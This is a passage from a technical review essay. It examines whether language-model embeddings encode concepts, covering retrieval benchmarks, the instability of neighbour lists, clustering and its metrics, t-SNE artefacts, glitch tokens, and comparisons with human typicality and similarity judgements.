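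Multi-vector models store and compare many more numbers than single-vector models. A passage of 100 tokens with 128 numbers each takes 12,800 numbers, compared with 1,024 for a typical single vector. *LEMUR* (2026) reduces the work by learning a single vector that is used to pick candidates for the full comparison. Doubling that vector from 1,024 to 2,048 numbers made searches faster, because the candidates were better and fewer had to be checked. Doubling it again raised recall further but made searches only slightly faster, because longer vectors take longer to search.

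The extra vectors help much less on ordinary searches. Formal and colleagues used 13 standard collections to compare models trained in nearly the same way, and the single-vector model averaged 57.9 against 58.9 for the multi-vector one. Scores on such collections don't predict scores on LIMIT. Among the models Weller and colleagues tested, Qwen3 Embed had the best average on standard collections but one of the worst results on LIMIT. LIMIT is an extreme case, in which the answers to different queries overlap far more than in normal use. It is more like searching product specifications or personnel files than a typical web search.

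### Where the information goes missing

These results should not be read as a ranking of how well systems capture meaning, because BM25 scores highly on LIMIT by matching strings of letters, with no representation of what the words mean. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89 per cent and Qwen3's by 39 per cent, which left BM25 behind most of the single-vector models. Embeddings are supposed to be better at matching synonyms, but a thesaurus also links synonyms, so the result fits the view that embeddings work like a thesaurus as well as the view that they capture concepts.

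The failures are equally weak evidence against the concept reading, because language models can do the task when they don't have to compress each profile. Weller and colleagues gave one such model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries in one prompt, and it answered every query correctly. The comparison is uneven, though, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is much more capable than the embedding models.

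Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) make a fairer comparison in *Latent Terms*. They left existing search models unchanged and trained a second, small network to describe each token's contextual embedding with 16 features out of a possible 32,768. They then ran BM25 on the features as if they were words. On LIMIT this did substantially better than the same models' usual scoring, although the small network had learned only to reconstruct contextual embeddings from web text and had seen no queries paired with answers. The tokens' vectors therefore still contained the distinctions that LIMIT requires, and a good part of the loss came from merging those vectors into one.

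A person who reads that Jon likes quokkas, apples and 46 other things can then pick out any one of them. If a single position in a space can carry the whole meaning of a text, it should make this possible too, but in current single-vector models it mostly doesn't. A set of contextual embeddings, one for each token, comes much closer.

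## Inspection: neighbour lists and clusters in trained models

Search tests measure how well an embedding space works for one task, but researchers can also inspect the space directly, by listing a token's nearest neighbours or by having a program divide the whole vocabulary into clusters. In many of these groups, the tokens have an obvious meaning in common. In others, they are alike only in spelling, topic or lack of training data.

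### What neighbour lists contain

In the static embeddings of language models, a word's closest neighbours are often other forms of the same word. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, compared token embeddings in dozens of open models. Much of the high similarity was among variants like "cat", "Cat" and "cats", which are separate tokens. "Cat" and "dog" were less similar. Guha speculates that both are similar to a shared direction for "animal" and only indirectly to each other. The well-known analogy king − man + woman ≈ queen also held only weakly. "Queen" was only somewhere in the top 40 neighbours of the result, even after Guha had removed every token containing "king", "woman" or "women".

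A word's nearest neighbours can also include its opposites. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) surveys ways of fooling language software by swapping words for near-synonyms. Attackers who take the synonyms from GloVe neighbours also get antonyms, and words that fit the wrong sense of the original. One remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts the trained vectors using dictionary lists of synonyms and antonyms, which supply the distinction between "hot" and "cold" that the neighbour lists lack.

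Other neighbours belong to the same scene as the word. In *Distilling Semantic Concept Embeddings from Contrastively Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2023), "milk" was the second nearest neighbour of "milkman" in two sets of embeddings. In a third set, neighbours were more often things of the same kind, but "cow" was still near "milkman".

In models trained on many languages, a token's nearest neighbours may be translations of it. *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (2023) compared two such models of similar size and general purpose. In mT5-XL, a token's 50 nearest neighbours were often direct translations, and came from an average of 7.61 Unicode categories, which correspond roughly to writing systems. In XLM-R-XL, the neighbours were mostly related words in the same language, and came from an average of 1.64 categories. A list of translations looks more like a concept, since its members share a meaning but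 almost no contexts. But the two models produced different kinds of list, so learning many languages does not necessarily lead to either kind.

### The same word after retraining

Neighbour lists also depend on the training text. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, trained embeddings on three collections and looked up "marijuana" in each. Its neighbours included "testing", "steroid" and "suspensions" in sports news, "tobacco" and "caffeine" in a science forum, and "heroin", "kilograms" and "distribute" in the opinions of a US appeals court. Reading these lists as three attitudes to the drug would be safe only if retraining on the same kind of text gave the same lists.

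A word's nearest neighbours often change when the same model is retrained on the same text. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, trained word2vec three times on arts articles from the *New York Times*, changing only the random starting numbers. They compared the ten nearest neighbours of "international", which occurs 106 times in those articles. The three pairs of runs shared four, three and five neighbours, and only "metropolitan" and "national" appeared in all three lists. In a separate test, frequent words were mostly stable and rare ones unstable, while words of middling frequency varied widely in stability.

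Antoniak and Mimno changed the text instead. They drew documents at random from a collection, allowing repeats, until the sample was as large as the collection. Such a sample leaves out about 37 per cent of the documents. Neighbour lists changed more from sample to sample than from seed to seed, and sometimes two top-ten lists for the same word shared no words. In opinions from another appeals court, the neighbours of "abortion" concerned surgery and viability in one run, and jails, visits and pain in the next. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging cosine similarities over many such samples, and found that about 20 were enough.

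*Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages* (2020), which used Wikipedia text in 26 languages, found that the choice of random seed mattered as much as the sample of text. The court opinions were few and long, so leaving some out removed whole subjects, which may explain why the results differed.

Language models train on far more text, which should make the neighbour lists for common words more stable. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained from different seeds agree best on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the". But they compared predictions, and two models can make the same predictions with differently arranged vectors. *Context Staircase* (2026) gives an example with small models trained on addition. Changing only the seed gave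 the number tokens visibly different layouts, each matching a different wave pattern in the statistics of the task. So a layout can reflect the data accurately and still be one of several that training could have produced.

### How programs draw clusters

K-means is the usual method for a large vocabulary:

1. Choose the number of clusters, k, and k starting centres, for example k of the vectors picked at random.
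2. Assign every vector to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no vector changes cluster.

Each round of k-means reduces the total squared distance between the vectors and their centres, but the procedure can stop at a poor solution. Suppose the token "cat" lies at (0, 0), "Cat" at (0, 1), "dog" at (3, 0) and "Dog" at (3, 1). If "cat" and "dog" are the starting centres, k-means separates the cats from the dogs, and the total squared distance is 1. If "cat" and "Cat" are the starting centres, it separates the lower-case tokens from the capitalised ones. The total is then 9, but k-means stops there because every token is already nearest to its own centre. Programs therefore run k-means from several sets of starting centres and keep the result with the lowest total.

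Hierarchical clustering starts with each vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. This produces a tree that one can cut at any height. Density-based methods join points that have enough neighbours within a set radius and leave out isolated points. They don't require the number of clusters in advance, but someone still has to choose the radius, which is difficult when most distances are nearly equal.

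### Checking the clusters

K-means returns k clusters even from pure noise, and a larger k always allows a lower total distance. The silhouette score is a common guide to choosing k. For each point, let a be the average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. The lower-case token "cat" scores 0.68 when the clusters are cats and dogs, and −0.31 when they are lower-case and capitalised tokens.

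In many dimensions, a low score doesn't rule out real clusters. The artificial clusters in 300 dimensions described earlier are easy to tell apart, yet they score only 0.29. There may also be no single right k, since a vocabulary can have one cluster for animals at a small k and separate clusters for birds and fish at a larger k.

To build a shuffled baseline, researchers assign the words at random to clusters of the same sizes as the real ones and repeat the same measurement. The real clusters should score much better. That alone doesn't show that the words in a cluster share a meaning, because clusters based on capital letters or word endings would also beat random ones on many measures.

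To test stability, one clusters again from new starting centres, or retrains the model, and compares the two results. The comparison needs a measure that allows for chance. Mutual information (MI) is the number of bits that a word's group in one clustering reveals about its group in the other. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects it:

AMI = (MI − E) / (½(H₁ + H₂) − E)

H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two groupings, meaning the average number of bits needed to specify a word's group. E is the average MI over all ways of assigning the words to groups of the same sizes. AMI is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones.

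Suppose the correct grouping is animals (bird, fish) and plants (flower, tree):

| Clusters found | MI | E | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird, fish / flower, tree | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| bird, fish / flower / tree | 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| bird, flower / fish, tree | 0 | 0.33 | −0.50 |
| bird / fish / flower / tree | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, every word has its own cluster, so the cluster trivially determines the word's category. Without the correction, dividing MI by the average entropy would give this useless clustering a score of 0.67. The correction matters most when there are many small clusters, as there usually are in a large vocabulary.

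### Clusters that exist only in the picture

Most people see clusters of embeddings in a two-dimensional plot made by a program called t-SNE or a newer one, UMAP. T-SNE converts distances into the probability that point i would pick point j as a neighbour:

p(j|i) = e^(−D_ij/2σ²) / Σ e^(−D_ik/2σ²)

Here D is the squared distance, the sum runs over all the other points k, and σ is set for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The program then arranges dots on the page so that the distances between them give similar probabilities.

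Adding the same amount to every squared distance doesn't change t-SNE's probabilities, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction that defines them by the same factor. Suppose that points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 2 apart, which gives a silhouette score of 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to √101 ≈ 10.05 and √104 ≈ 10.20. The score falls to 0.01, but t-SNE draws the same picture.

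*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that perfectly separated clusters in a t-SNE plot can come from data with almost no separation. The order of each point's neighbours stays the same, so the plot exaggerates the strength of the clusters but does not invent neighbours. The problem is worse when points are almost equally far apart. With 200 such points, changing the squared distances by about 1 per cent produced completely different plots. Plots can also hide clusters. In one test, adding a single point midway between two clear clusters made the division between them disappear from the plot.

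Their proofs don't cover UMAP, but it has a similar limitation. It subtracts each point's distance to its nearest neighbour from that point's other distances, so adding a constant to all the distances also doesn't change the plot. A plot can suggest what to measure in the full space, but it can't replace those measurements. *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* used UMAP plots to show how the two models arrange languages, but the counts of writing systems among the neighbours are better evidence.

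### A lexical store in RoBERTa

*Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025) is the most direct attempt to infer meaning from clusters. It examines whether a language model has something like a lexical store, with an entry for each word that contains information about its meaning. Alternatively, static embeddings may be mere placeholders, and meaning may enter only when the model's layers mix in the context. This second view corresponds to meaning eliminativism, the position in the philosophy of language that speakers need no fixed store of word meanings.

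The researchers used k-means to divide the static embeddings of RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model with 50,265 tokens and 768 dimensions, into 200 clusters of between 1 and 1,524 tokens. After reading them all, they set aside 74 that consisted of symbols, pieces of words or a few forms of one word. They listed 67 as clear examples of clusters united by meaning, including body parts, time zones, sports teams, words about smell, and Halloween figures such as "vampire" and "dragons". Some clusters grouped things of one kind, like the body parts, while others grouped words related to a topic, like "medications", "pharmaceutical", "chemicals" and "bacteria".

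A second study tested the clusters against people's ratings of thousands of words. The ratings covered how pleasant a word is (valence), how concrete it is, how taboo it is, how much its sound or appearance resembles its meaning (iconicity), and the age at which people learn it. For each cluster, the researchers calculated the probability of getting its mix of ratings by drawing words at random from all the rated words, and compared this with the probabilities for 100,000 random draws of the same size. One cluster contains "horrible", "bizarre" and "disgusting". Of its 340 words with a valence rating, 79 per cent fall in the three most unpleasant of eight bands, compared with 18 per cent of all the rated words.

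| Rating | Clusters with an improbable mix, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Concreteness | 60 |
| Age of learning | 36 |
| Valence | 27 |
| Iconicity | 9 |
| Taboo | 6 |

In all, 73 clusters stood out on at least one rating. Grindrod and Grindrod discounted three results because very few words in those clusters had ratings, and they doubted the iconicity results. They concluded that static embeddings contain a wide range of information about meaning, that meaning eliminativism is false of language models, and that such models "still require a lexical store".

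Luck is very unlikely to explain the ratings, because the threshold was 5 in 100,000, and a thousand tests should produce a false alarm in only about one in twenty repetitions of the study. The study's weakness is that it compared each cluster with words drawn at random. The cluster that the researchers labelled "Commerce" has "transformation", "implementation", "reduction", "evaluation" and "inception" nearest its centre. These have little to do with commerce, but they all end in "-tion", and such words are mostly abstract. A program that sorted words by their last four letters would probably pass the concreteness test too. People also learn common words earlier, so a cluster of common words would pass the test for age of learning. Grindrod and Grindrod acknowledge that a cluster may reflect a correlated property, but think it implausible that grammar and word form could explain all the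 results. The valence results support them best, because little in the spelling of "horrible" and "disgusting" marks them as unpleasant.

Spelling also shapes some of the 67 clusters. RoBERTa has separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it. " Michael" and " Robert" are in a cluster of first names, while "Michael" and "Robert" without the space are in another. If these clusters are entries in a lexicon, the same names appear in two separate entries.

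The researchers also supplied the labels themselves, knowing what they were looking for, and reported only one clustering, with one value of k. Assigning each token to a single cluster may also lose a lot of information. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) looked for groups of tokens in the unembedding vectors of Qwen3.5-2B with a small network that lets a token belong to several groups. A third training run of this network recovered 72 to 75 per cent of the tokens on which two other runs agreed. Weighted nearest neighbours recovered 43 to 49 per cent, and ordinary clustering recovered only 21 per cent in one of the two settings. The third run had an advantage because the same method had defined the target, but this doesn't account for the gap between neighbours and clusters.

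The study shows that RoBERTa's static embeddings carry semantic information; the valence clusters alone would be hard to explain otherwise. Clustering cannot establish the claim that the model *requires* this information, and nobody changed the vectors to see what the model would do without it. RoBERTa also uses the same vectors at its output to score candidate words, so training could have grouped words that fit the same gaps because this helps with scoring, even if the model made little use of the grouping at its input. The result is compatible with both the thesaurus reading and the concept reading, since a printed thesaurus is also a lexical store.

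### Tokens that training hardly touched

Some clusters have no shared meaning. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, ran k-means on the token embeddings of GPT models and found many sensible clusters that persisted when the starting centres changed. But the token nearest to a cluster's centre was often one of the same few oddities, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "InstoreAndOnline". These tokens rarely belonged to that cluster and tended to gather in a few clusters of their own. ChatGPT could not repeat many of them, and answered "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp".

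The odd tokens lay near the centre of the whole vocabulary. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, the average token is 1.00 from that centre and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.06 from it. If a cluster's centre is 0.5 from the overall centre, then by Pythagoras the cluster's members are typically √(1 − 0.25) = 0.87 from the cluster's centre, while a token near the overall centre is only about 0.5 from the cluster's centre. The stray token is therefore closer to the cluster's centre than the members typically are, just as central points become hubs.

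In comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, readers soon traced several of the strings to usernames from a Reddit forum whose members take turns counting upwards. Apparently, the names were common enough in the text used to choose the vocabulary to become tokens, but the text used to train the model lacked most of those posts.

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) explain why such tokens bunch together. If a model has separate input and output vectors, as GPT-J does, training never corrects the input vector of a token that doesn't appear in the training data. The vector stays near its small starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training penalises large numbers. Each training step also lowers the score of every token except the correct next one. Tokens that are never correct are pushed down in almost the same way, so their output vectors end up pointing in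 the same direction. GPT-2 uses one set of vectors for both input and output, so these tokens should bunch there as well, but not necessarily near the centre. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins report that they are near the centre in the smallest GPT-2 and unusually far from it in the largest. The reason for this difference remains unclear.

Such clusters are useful for finding faults. Li et al. (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, studied 7,895 "glitch tokens" and built a detector that looks for clusters of them. Land and Bartolo confirmed that, in most models, between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the vocabulary was badly under-trained. They also found that in OLMo, an open model, measures such as the length of a token's input vector tracked how often the token had appeared in training, from the rarest tokens to the most common. A researcher who finds a cluster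 of rare technical terms should therefore check whether the terms cluster because they are rare or because they share a subject.

The problem persists in current models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or state its length. By this broad definition, 17.17 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary and 11.86 per cent of Qwen3.8-27B's are glitches. Models are bad at counting letters, so many of these tokens may have had plenty of training. In one example, a model took "fortawesome" to be a game about building forts, but correctly described an icon library when the user typed "fort awesome". Replacing each glitch token with smaller tokens that spell the same letters fixed 85 per cent of the glitches across ten models.

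This repair changes only the entries that the model looks up in its lexical store. The text and the rest of the model stay the same, yet the answers improve, so the entries matter and context often fails to make up for a bad one. The entries could still be mere labels, because a model also has to learn in training what to do with each label.

### Clusters from a model and from a co-occurrence graph

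If clusters only record word use, a simple table of co-occurrences should yield similar ones. Bounias and Ploux (2026), in *Geometry of Semantic Space*, made this comparison with about 10 million sentences from France's public consultation of 2019. Their units were cliques, sets of words such as (dance, opera, theatre) in which every pair co-occurs far more often than chance predicts. They built two graphs:

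- In the co-occurrence graph, two cliques have a link if their words have high PMI with one another, with a bonus for shared words.
- In the model's graph, two cliques have a link if their vectors are similar. Each clique's vector is the average of its words' contextual embeddings from CamemBERT, a French relative of RoBERTa.

The two spaces agreed only on close neighbours. Both placed cliques about the Alps and glaciers near (ice floe, melt), but the agreement faded after ten to fifteen cliques. Over about 1,100 cliques, the correlation between distance in one space and similarity in the other was −0.14, where −1 would be perfect agreement.

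A program then divided each graph into clusters. The largest cluster had 480 cliques in the model's graph and 181 in the co-occurrence graph. The model's graph also had many more tiny clusters. Bounias and Ploux judged the co-occurrence clusters more coherent. A random draw from one of the model's largest clusters produced (wind power, energy sector, nuclear power) and (noisy, conversation, music).

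On its face, this counts against the idea that language models refine word statistics into better concepts. But the test favoured the co-occurrence graph, which supplied the cliques and was built from the consultation, whereas CamemBERT had learned from general web text. The model's cosines were also bunched around 0.9, and a few cliques in its graph had up to 100 links, compared with a maximum of 25 in the co-occurrence graph. Hubs like these can join unrelated subjects into one large cluster. Coherence was judged from a few randomly drawn cliques, and some of the model's clusters look coherent, such as the one with (Amazon, Brazil, soy) and (biofuel, rapeseed). To show how much of the difference is due to the model, one could subtract the average vector before linking the cliques and have people rate the clusters without knowing which graph they came from.

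## Comparison with people: categories, typicality and similarity judgements

When someone reads through a set of clusters and names them, the same person is both choosing the names and judging whether they fit. Data from psychology allow an independent check. Since the 1970s, psychologists have recorded which things people put in a category, how typical they think each one is, and how similar they find pairs of things. If regions of an embedding space function as concepts, they should match these judgements about as well as one person's judgements match another's.

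### Recovering people's categories

In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani, Soffer and colleagues compared more than 40 models with people's ratings from three classic studies, by Eleanor Rosch in 1973 (48 items) and 1975 (552 items) and by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg in 1978 (449 items). The 1,049 items fall into 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing. People had rated how good an example of its category each item is. They rated an orange a better example of a fruit than a squash, and a dress a better example of clothing than a bandaid.

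For every item, the researchers took the static embedding and the contextual embedding from each layer as the model processed a sentence like "This is a robin." If a model split a word into several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors. They then used k-means to sort the items into as many clusters as there were human categories, and measured how well the clusters matched those categories with adjusted mutual information (AMI), where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

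Every model beat chance, with a mean AMI of about 0.45 for static embeddings and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Model size made little difference in English. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and did as well as models a hundred times larger. Word2vec and GloVe came close to the best layers of recent models.

The figure of 0.45 is doubtful. The paper's appendix lists static scores by model and dataset, and none is above 0.29. Llama-3.1-70B scores below 0.04 on all three datasets. The same table has negative values for normalised mutual information, which cannot be negative, so the table may be wrong too. The result for the best layers is more reliable, although picking the layer with the highest AMI inflates it slightly.

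An AMI of 0.55 also understates the agreement in one respect. The benchmark classifies a bandaid as clothing, so a model that groups it with medical supplies scores lower, even though people rated it a poor example of clothing.

BERT and similar models are trained to fill in gaps using the words on both sides, while models such as Llama use only the words that come before. When Shani and colleagues compared the few model families with matched training data, the gap-filling models still did better. They also tracked OLMo-7B through 57 stages of its training. Its AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps, then improved slowly up to step 557,000, while the best layer moved from the 29th to the 23rd.

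Models therefore recover categories fairly well, but so does word2vec, which is trained only on word statistics. A printed thesaurus would also do well, since it lists birds together.

### Typicality

A thesaurus does not normally rank its entries, so typicality is a harder test. Shani and colleagues computed the cosine between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated the results with people's ratings. These are some of the rank correlations for static embeddings:

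| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |

Most models in the study scored below 0.2. The best were word2vec, GloVe and CLIP, which learned to match captions with pictures. BERT's 0.38, the figure in the paper's main text, comes from the 1973 data alone. With only 48 items, the true value could be from about 0.1 to 0.6.

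The correlations were usually even weaker at the layer that recovered categories best. On the 1973 data, BERT's correlation fell from 0.38 to −0.12, but that of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, rose from −0.06 to 0.33. Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of categories but miss the internal structure that makes categories useful to people.

That conclusion depends on cosine being a good measure of typicality, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. Writers often use "bird" when the species doesn't matter or they don't know it. Because they use "bird" and the name of a species on different occasions, the two words can be far apart even when the species is a typical bird. Comparing each name with the average of all the bird names would avoid this problem. The paper's table captions describe that comparison, but its text describes a comparison with the word "bird",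 so it is unclear which one produced the numbers. Cosine is also a poor measure in models where a few coordinates dominate, which Parupudi found mostly in plain language models, the group that scored worst here.

Splitting words into pieces can't be the main reason for the low scores, although the average of several fragments may carry little of a word's meaning. Google's Gemma models split the items no more than BERT does, at 1.65 tokens per item, and still did worse.

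Static embeddings may also be the wrong place to look. Llama can learn in its later layers that robins are typical birds, while its static embeddings need only distinguish the tokens. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) notes that nobody has a general way to find which part of a model carries its knowledge of meaning. The researchers avoided this problem by giving each model 35,000 of the similarity questions that people had answered and building a space from the model's answers.

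Tests of what models produce do find typicality, though the early results were modest. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (2024) recounts that word2vec had a mean correlation of 0.29 with people's ratings over 16 categories, and that the best of 19 later models reached about 0.40. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) used the probabilities models gave to sentences such as "football is a sport", and found that models distinguished typical from atypical items much less sharply than people did. But *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023), which used Rosch's 1975 ratings, found that models' probabilities followed typicality in nearly every category. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), a study in Italian, models had to pick the more typical of two items. They did better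 when people's preferences for the two items were far apart, and for Llama-3.1-70B the difference was almost 20 per cent.

Recent models can favour typical examples even more than people do. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name a member of a category and compared their answers with people's first answers. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. Oak made up 95 per cent of the models' answers for trees, compared with 31 per cent of people's. Orange made up 14 per cent of people's answers for fruit but only 3 of the models' 828. *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature* (2026) found a similar pattern in word association, where larger models behaved like a single "prototypical" person.

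The weak correlations in static embeddings show that the cosine between two input vectors is a poor measure of what a model treats as typical, not that the model has no sense of typicality. Models' typicality judgements still differ from people's. Their top answers matched in only five of the 14 categories with full data.

### Does compact mean less meaningful?

The most ambitious claim in *From Tokens to Thoughts* is that models compress meaning more aggressively than people do and lose nuance as a result. It rests on a score for any grouping C of a set of items X:

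L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group)

The first term, complexity, is the number of bits of information gained about an item's identity by knowing its group. If the groups are equal in size, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups. The second term, distortion, represents the meaning lost by treating the members of a group as the same. A lower L is better. Shani and colleagues set β to 1.

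The four tokens from the k-means example show how it works. They were "cat" at (0, 0), "Cat" at (0, 1), "dog" at (3, 0) and "Dog" at (3, 1).

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Cats / dogs | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Lower case / capitals | 1 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Each token alone | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |

In every model, the k-means clusters had a lower L (complexity plus weighted distortion) than people's categories. Shani and colleagues infer that models are biased towards statistical compression, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these are richer and more flexible.

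The result of the comparison was almost inevitable. People's categories have no vectors of their own, so their distortion has to be measured in a model's space, and k-means chooses clusters to make that same distortion as small as it can. One model's clusters would very probably also have more distortion in another model's space than k-means clusters fitted to that space. The same would happen in a space built from people's similarity judgements, and nobody would take that as evidence that people over-compress.

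The formula also contradicts the inference that the k-means clusters preserve less meaning than people's categories. Its distortion term represents lost meaning, and at the same complexity the clusters have less distortion, so by this measure they preserve more meaning. Claiming that they preserve less would require another measure of richness. The higher spread of the human categories cannot be that measure, because the formula already counts it as a loss.

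Comparing models is also difficult because L depends on the scale of the vectors. Tripling every coordinate in the example raises the distortion of the cats-and-dogs grouping from 0.25 to 2.25 and its L to 3.25. Leaving each token in its own group then gives a lower L, 2.00, even though the tokens' relations to one another are the same. Unless the vectors have a common scale, a model can look more efficient just because its coordinates are smaller.

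Earlier research came to the opposite conclusion, that human categories are efficient. It used the information bottleneck, which compresses one variable while keeping as much information as possible about another. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes how this works for colour words. The items are 330 standard colour chips, and the meaning of each is a bell curve centred on the chip, which is wider when people find it harder to tell the chip from its neighbours. A good set of colour words is small but still lets a listener work out roughly which chip the speaker saw. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, found that colour naming across languages is close to the best possible trade-off. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such second variable. They used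 closeness in the embedding space instead, so their finding that people's categories look inefficient depends on judging them by a model's geometry rather than by what people see and need to tell each other.

*Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026) reports that categories like people's can emerge in a language model through the same principle, although other leading models produced simpler systems. There is also no evidence that a low L harms a model. Across 13 models, Shani and colleagues found no reliable correlation between L and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but with so few models only a correlation above about 0.55 would have been detectable.

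### Relatedness and similarity

Psychologists objected to word vectors long before language models. One objection is that the vectors don't distinguish related words from similar ones. Coffee and cup are related, but a cup is much more like a bowl. Static embeddings match people's ratings of relatedness well, and *Vector-space models of semantic representation from a cognitive perspective* (Günther, Rinaldi and Marelli, 2019) cites correlations of around 0.8. The correlation is only 0.46 for static embeddings from FastText, a relative of word2vec, on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people rated for similarity rather than relatedness.

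Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, got much better results from a language model by changing what they gave it. They used a reverse dictionary, in which the user supplies a description and the model supplies the word:

1. Show the model some examples, each a description followed by an arrow and the right word.
2. Add a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and an arrow.
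3. Take the contextual embedding from which the model is about to produce "moon", and use it as the vector for the concept.

Given descriptions of everyday objects, Llama 3 70B produced exactly the right word for 80 per cent of them after one example and 89 per cent after 24. The model did more than copy, because it could recover from a misleading example. When the only example paired the description being tested with a nonsense label, the model repeated the label, but it went back to the right word as correct examples of other things were added. Scrambling the word order of a description made the answers worse, so word order mattered as well as word choice.

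The researchers compared these vectors with FastText and with "sense vectors", which give each dictionary sense of a word its own position.

| Test | Llama 3 70B | Sense vectors | FastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with SimLex-999 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Choosing the odd one out of three | 52.4% | 49.7% | 43.5% |
| Assigning objects to categories | 90.6% | 85.1% | 77.9% |

In the odd-one-out test, people had seen pictures of the three objects. Guessing would score 33 per cent, and because people disagree with one another, the highest achievable score is about 68 per cent. Llama's vectors cover 55 per cent of the range between these scores and the sense vectors cover 48 per cent, a much smaller improvement for Llama than on SimLex-999. Llama did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture.

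The category result can't be compared with the AMI of 0.55. Xu and colleagues assigned each object to the nearest average of a known category, whereas k-means grouped the objects without category labels.

Xu and colleagues' results are good evidence that a language model can compute vectors that reflect similarity and not just relatedness. It is less clear how much the model contributes, because a good description already contains some information about similarity. Someone defining a cup usually starts by calling it a container, which separates it from coffee and groups it with bowls. FastText was given only the word. Giving the same descriptions to an older embedding model would show how much Llama adds. Xu and colleagues also caution that models don't necessarily use these vectors when they write ordinary text.

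When a single vector represents a whole text, relatedness still affects how similar two texts appear. Two answers to the same question share a topic even if they say different things about it. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate how similar in meaning 90 pairs of chatbot answers were. Embedding similarity correlated with the ratings at 0.42, and matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.61. With 90 pairs the difference is only suggestive, but it fits the search results, where merging many vectors into one lost the details.

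### Opposites and scales

A related complaint is that opposites such as "hot" and "cold" are neighbours. Their closeness is reasonable in one sense, since both words describe temperature and many people who hear "hot" immediately think of "cold". But a reader of the vectors needs a way to see how the two differ.

Semantic projection offers one. Gabriel Grand and colleagues, who published the method in 2022, drew a line through the space from words such as "small" and "tiny" to words such as "large" and "huge", and read off where the names of animals fell along it. An invented example shows what this adds to cosine. The coordinates are size, danger, and everything that animals have in common:

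- wasp = (−2, 2, 5)
- tiger = (1, 2, 5)
- cow = (1, −2, 5)

The cosine similarity is 0.86 between wasp and tiger and 0.73 between cow and tiger, so the wasp is the tiger's nearest neighbour. Along the line for size, the tiger and the cow are at the same point and the wasp is far below them. Along the line for danger, the tiger and the wasp are together. A single list of neighbours has to mix these comparisons, while people switch between them depending on the question.

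The projections agreed with people's ratings for many combinations of category and scale. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with their vectors from Llama on 52 combinations, such as animals by speed. The median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82, and 48 of the correlations were above 0.5. The vectors did better than the best static embeddings on most scales. The worst result was for clothing by age.

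People who compare embeddings to a thesaurus usually reply that the researcher supplies the scale. The researcher does choose its two ends, but the words "small" and "large" contain no information about wasps and tigers, so the order of the animals must come from the vectors. A printed thesaurus could not supply that order, but a large enough record of usage could, because writers put "huge" near "elephant" more often than near "wasp". Projection therefore counts against comparing embeddings to an ordinary thesaurus, but it doesn't rule out the view that embeddings only record which words go together.

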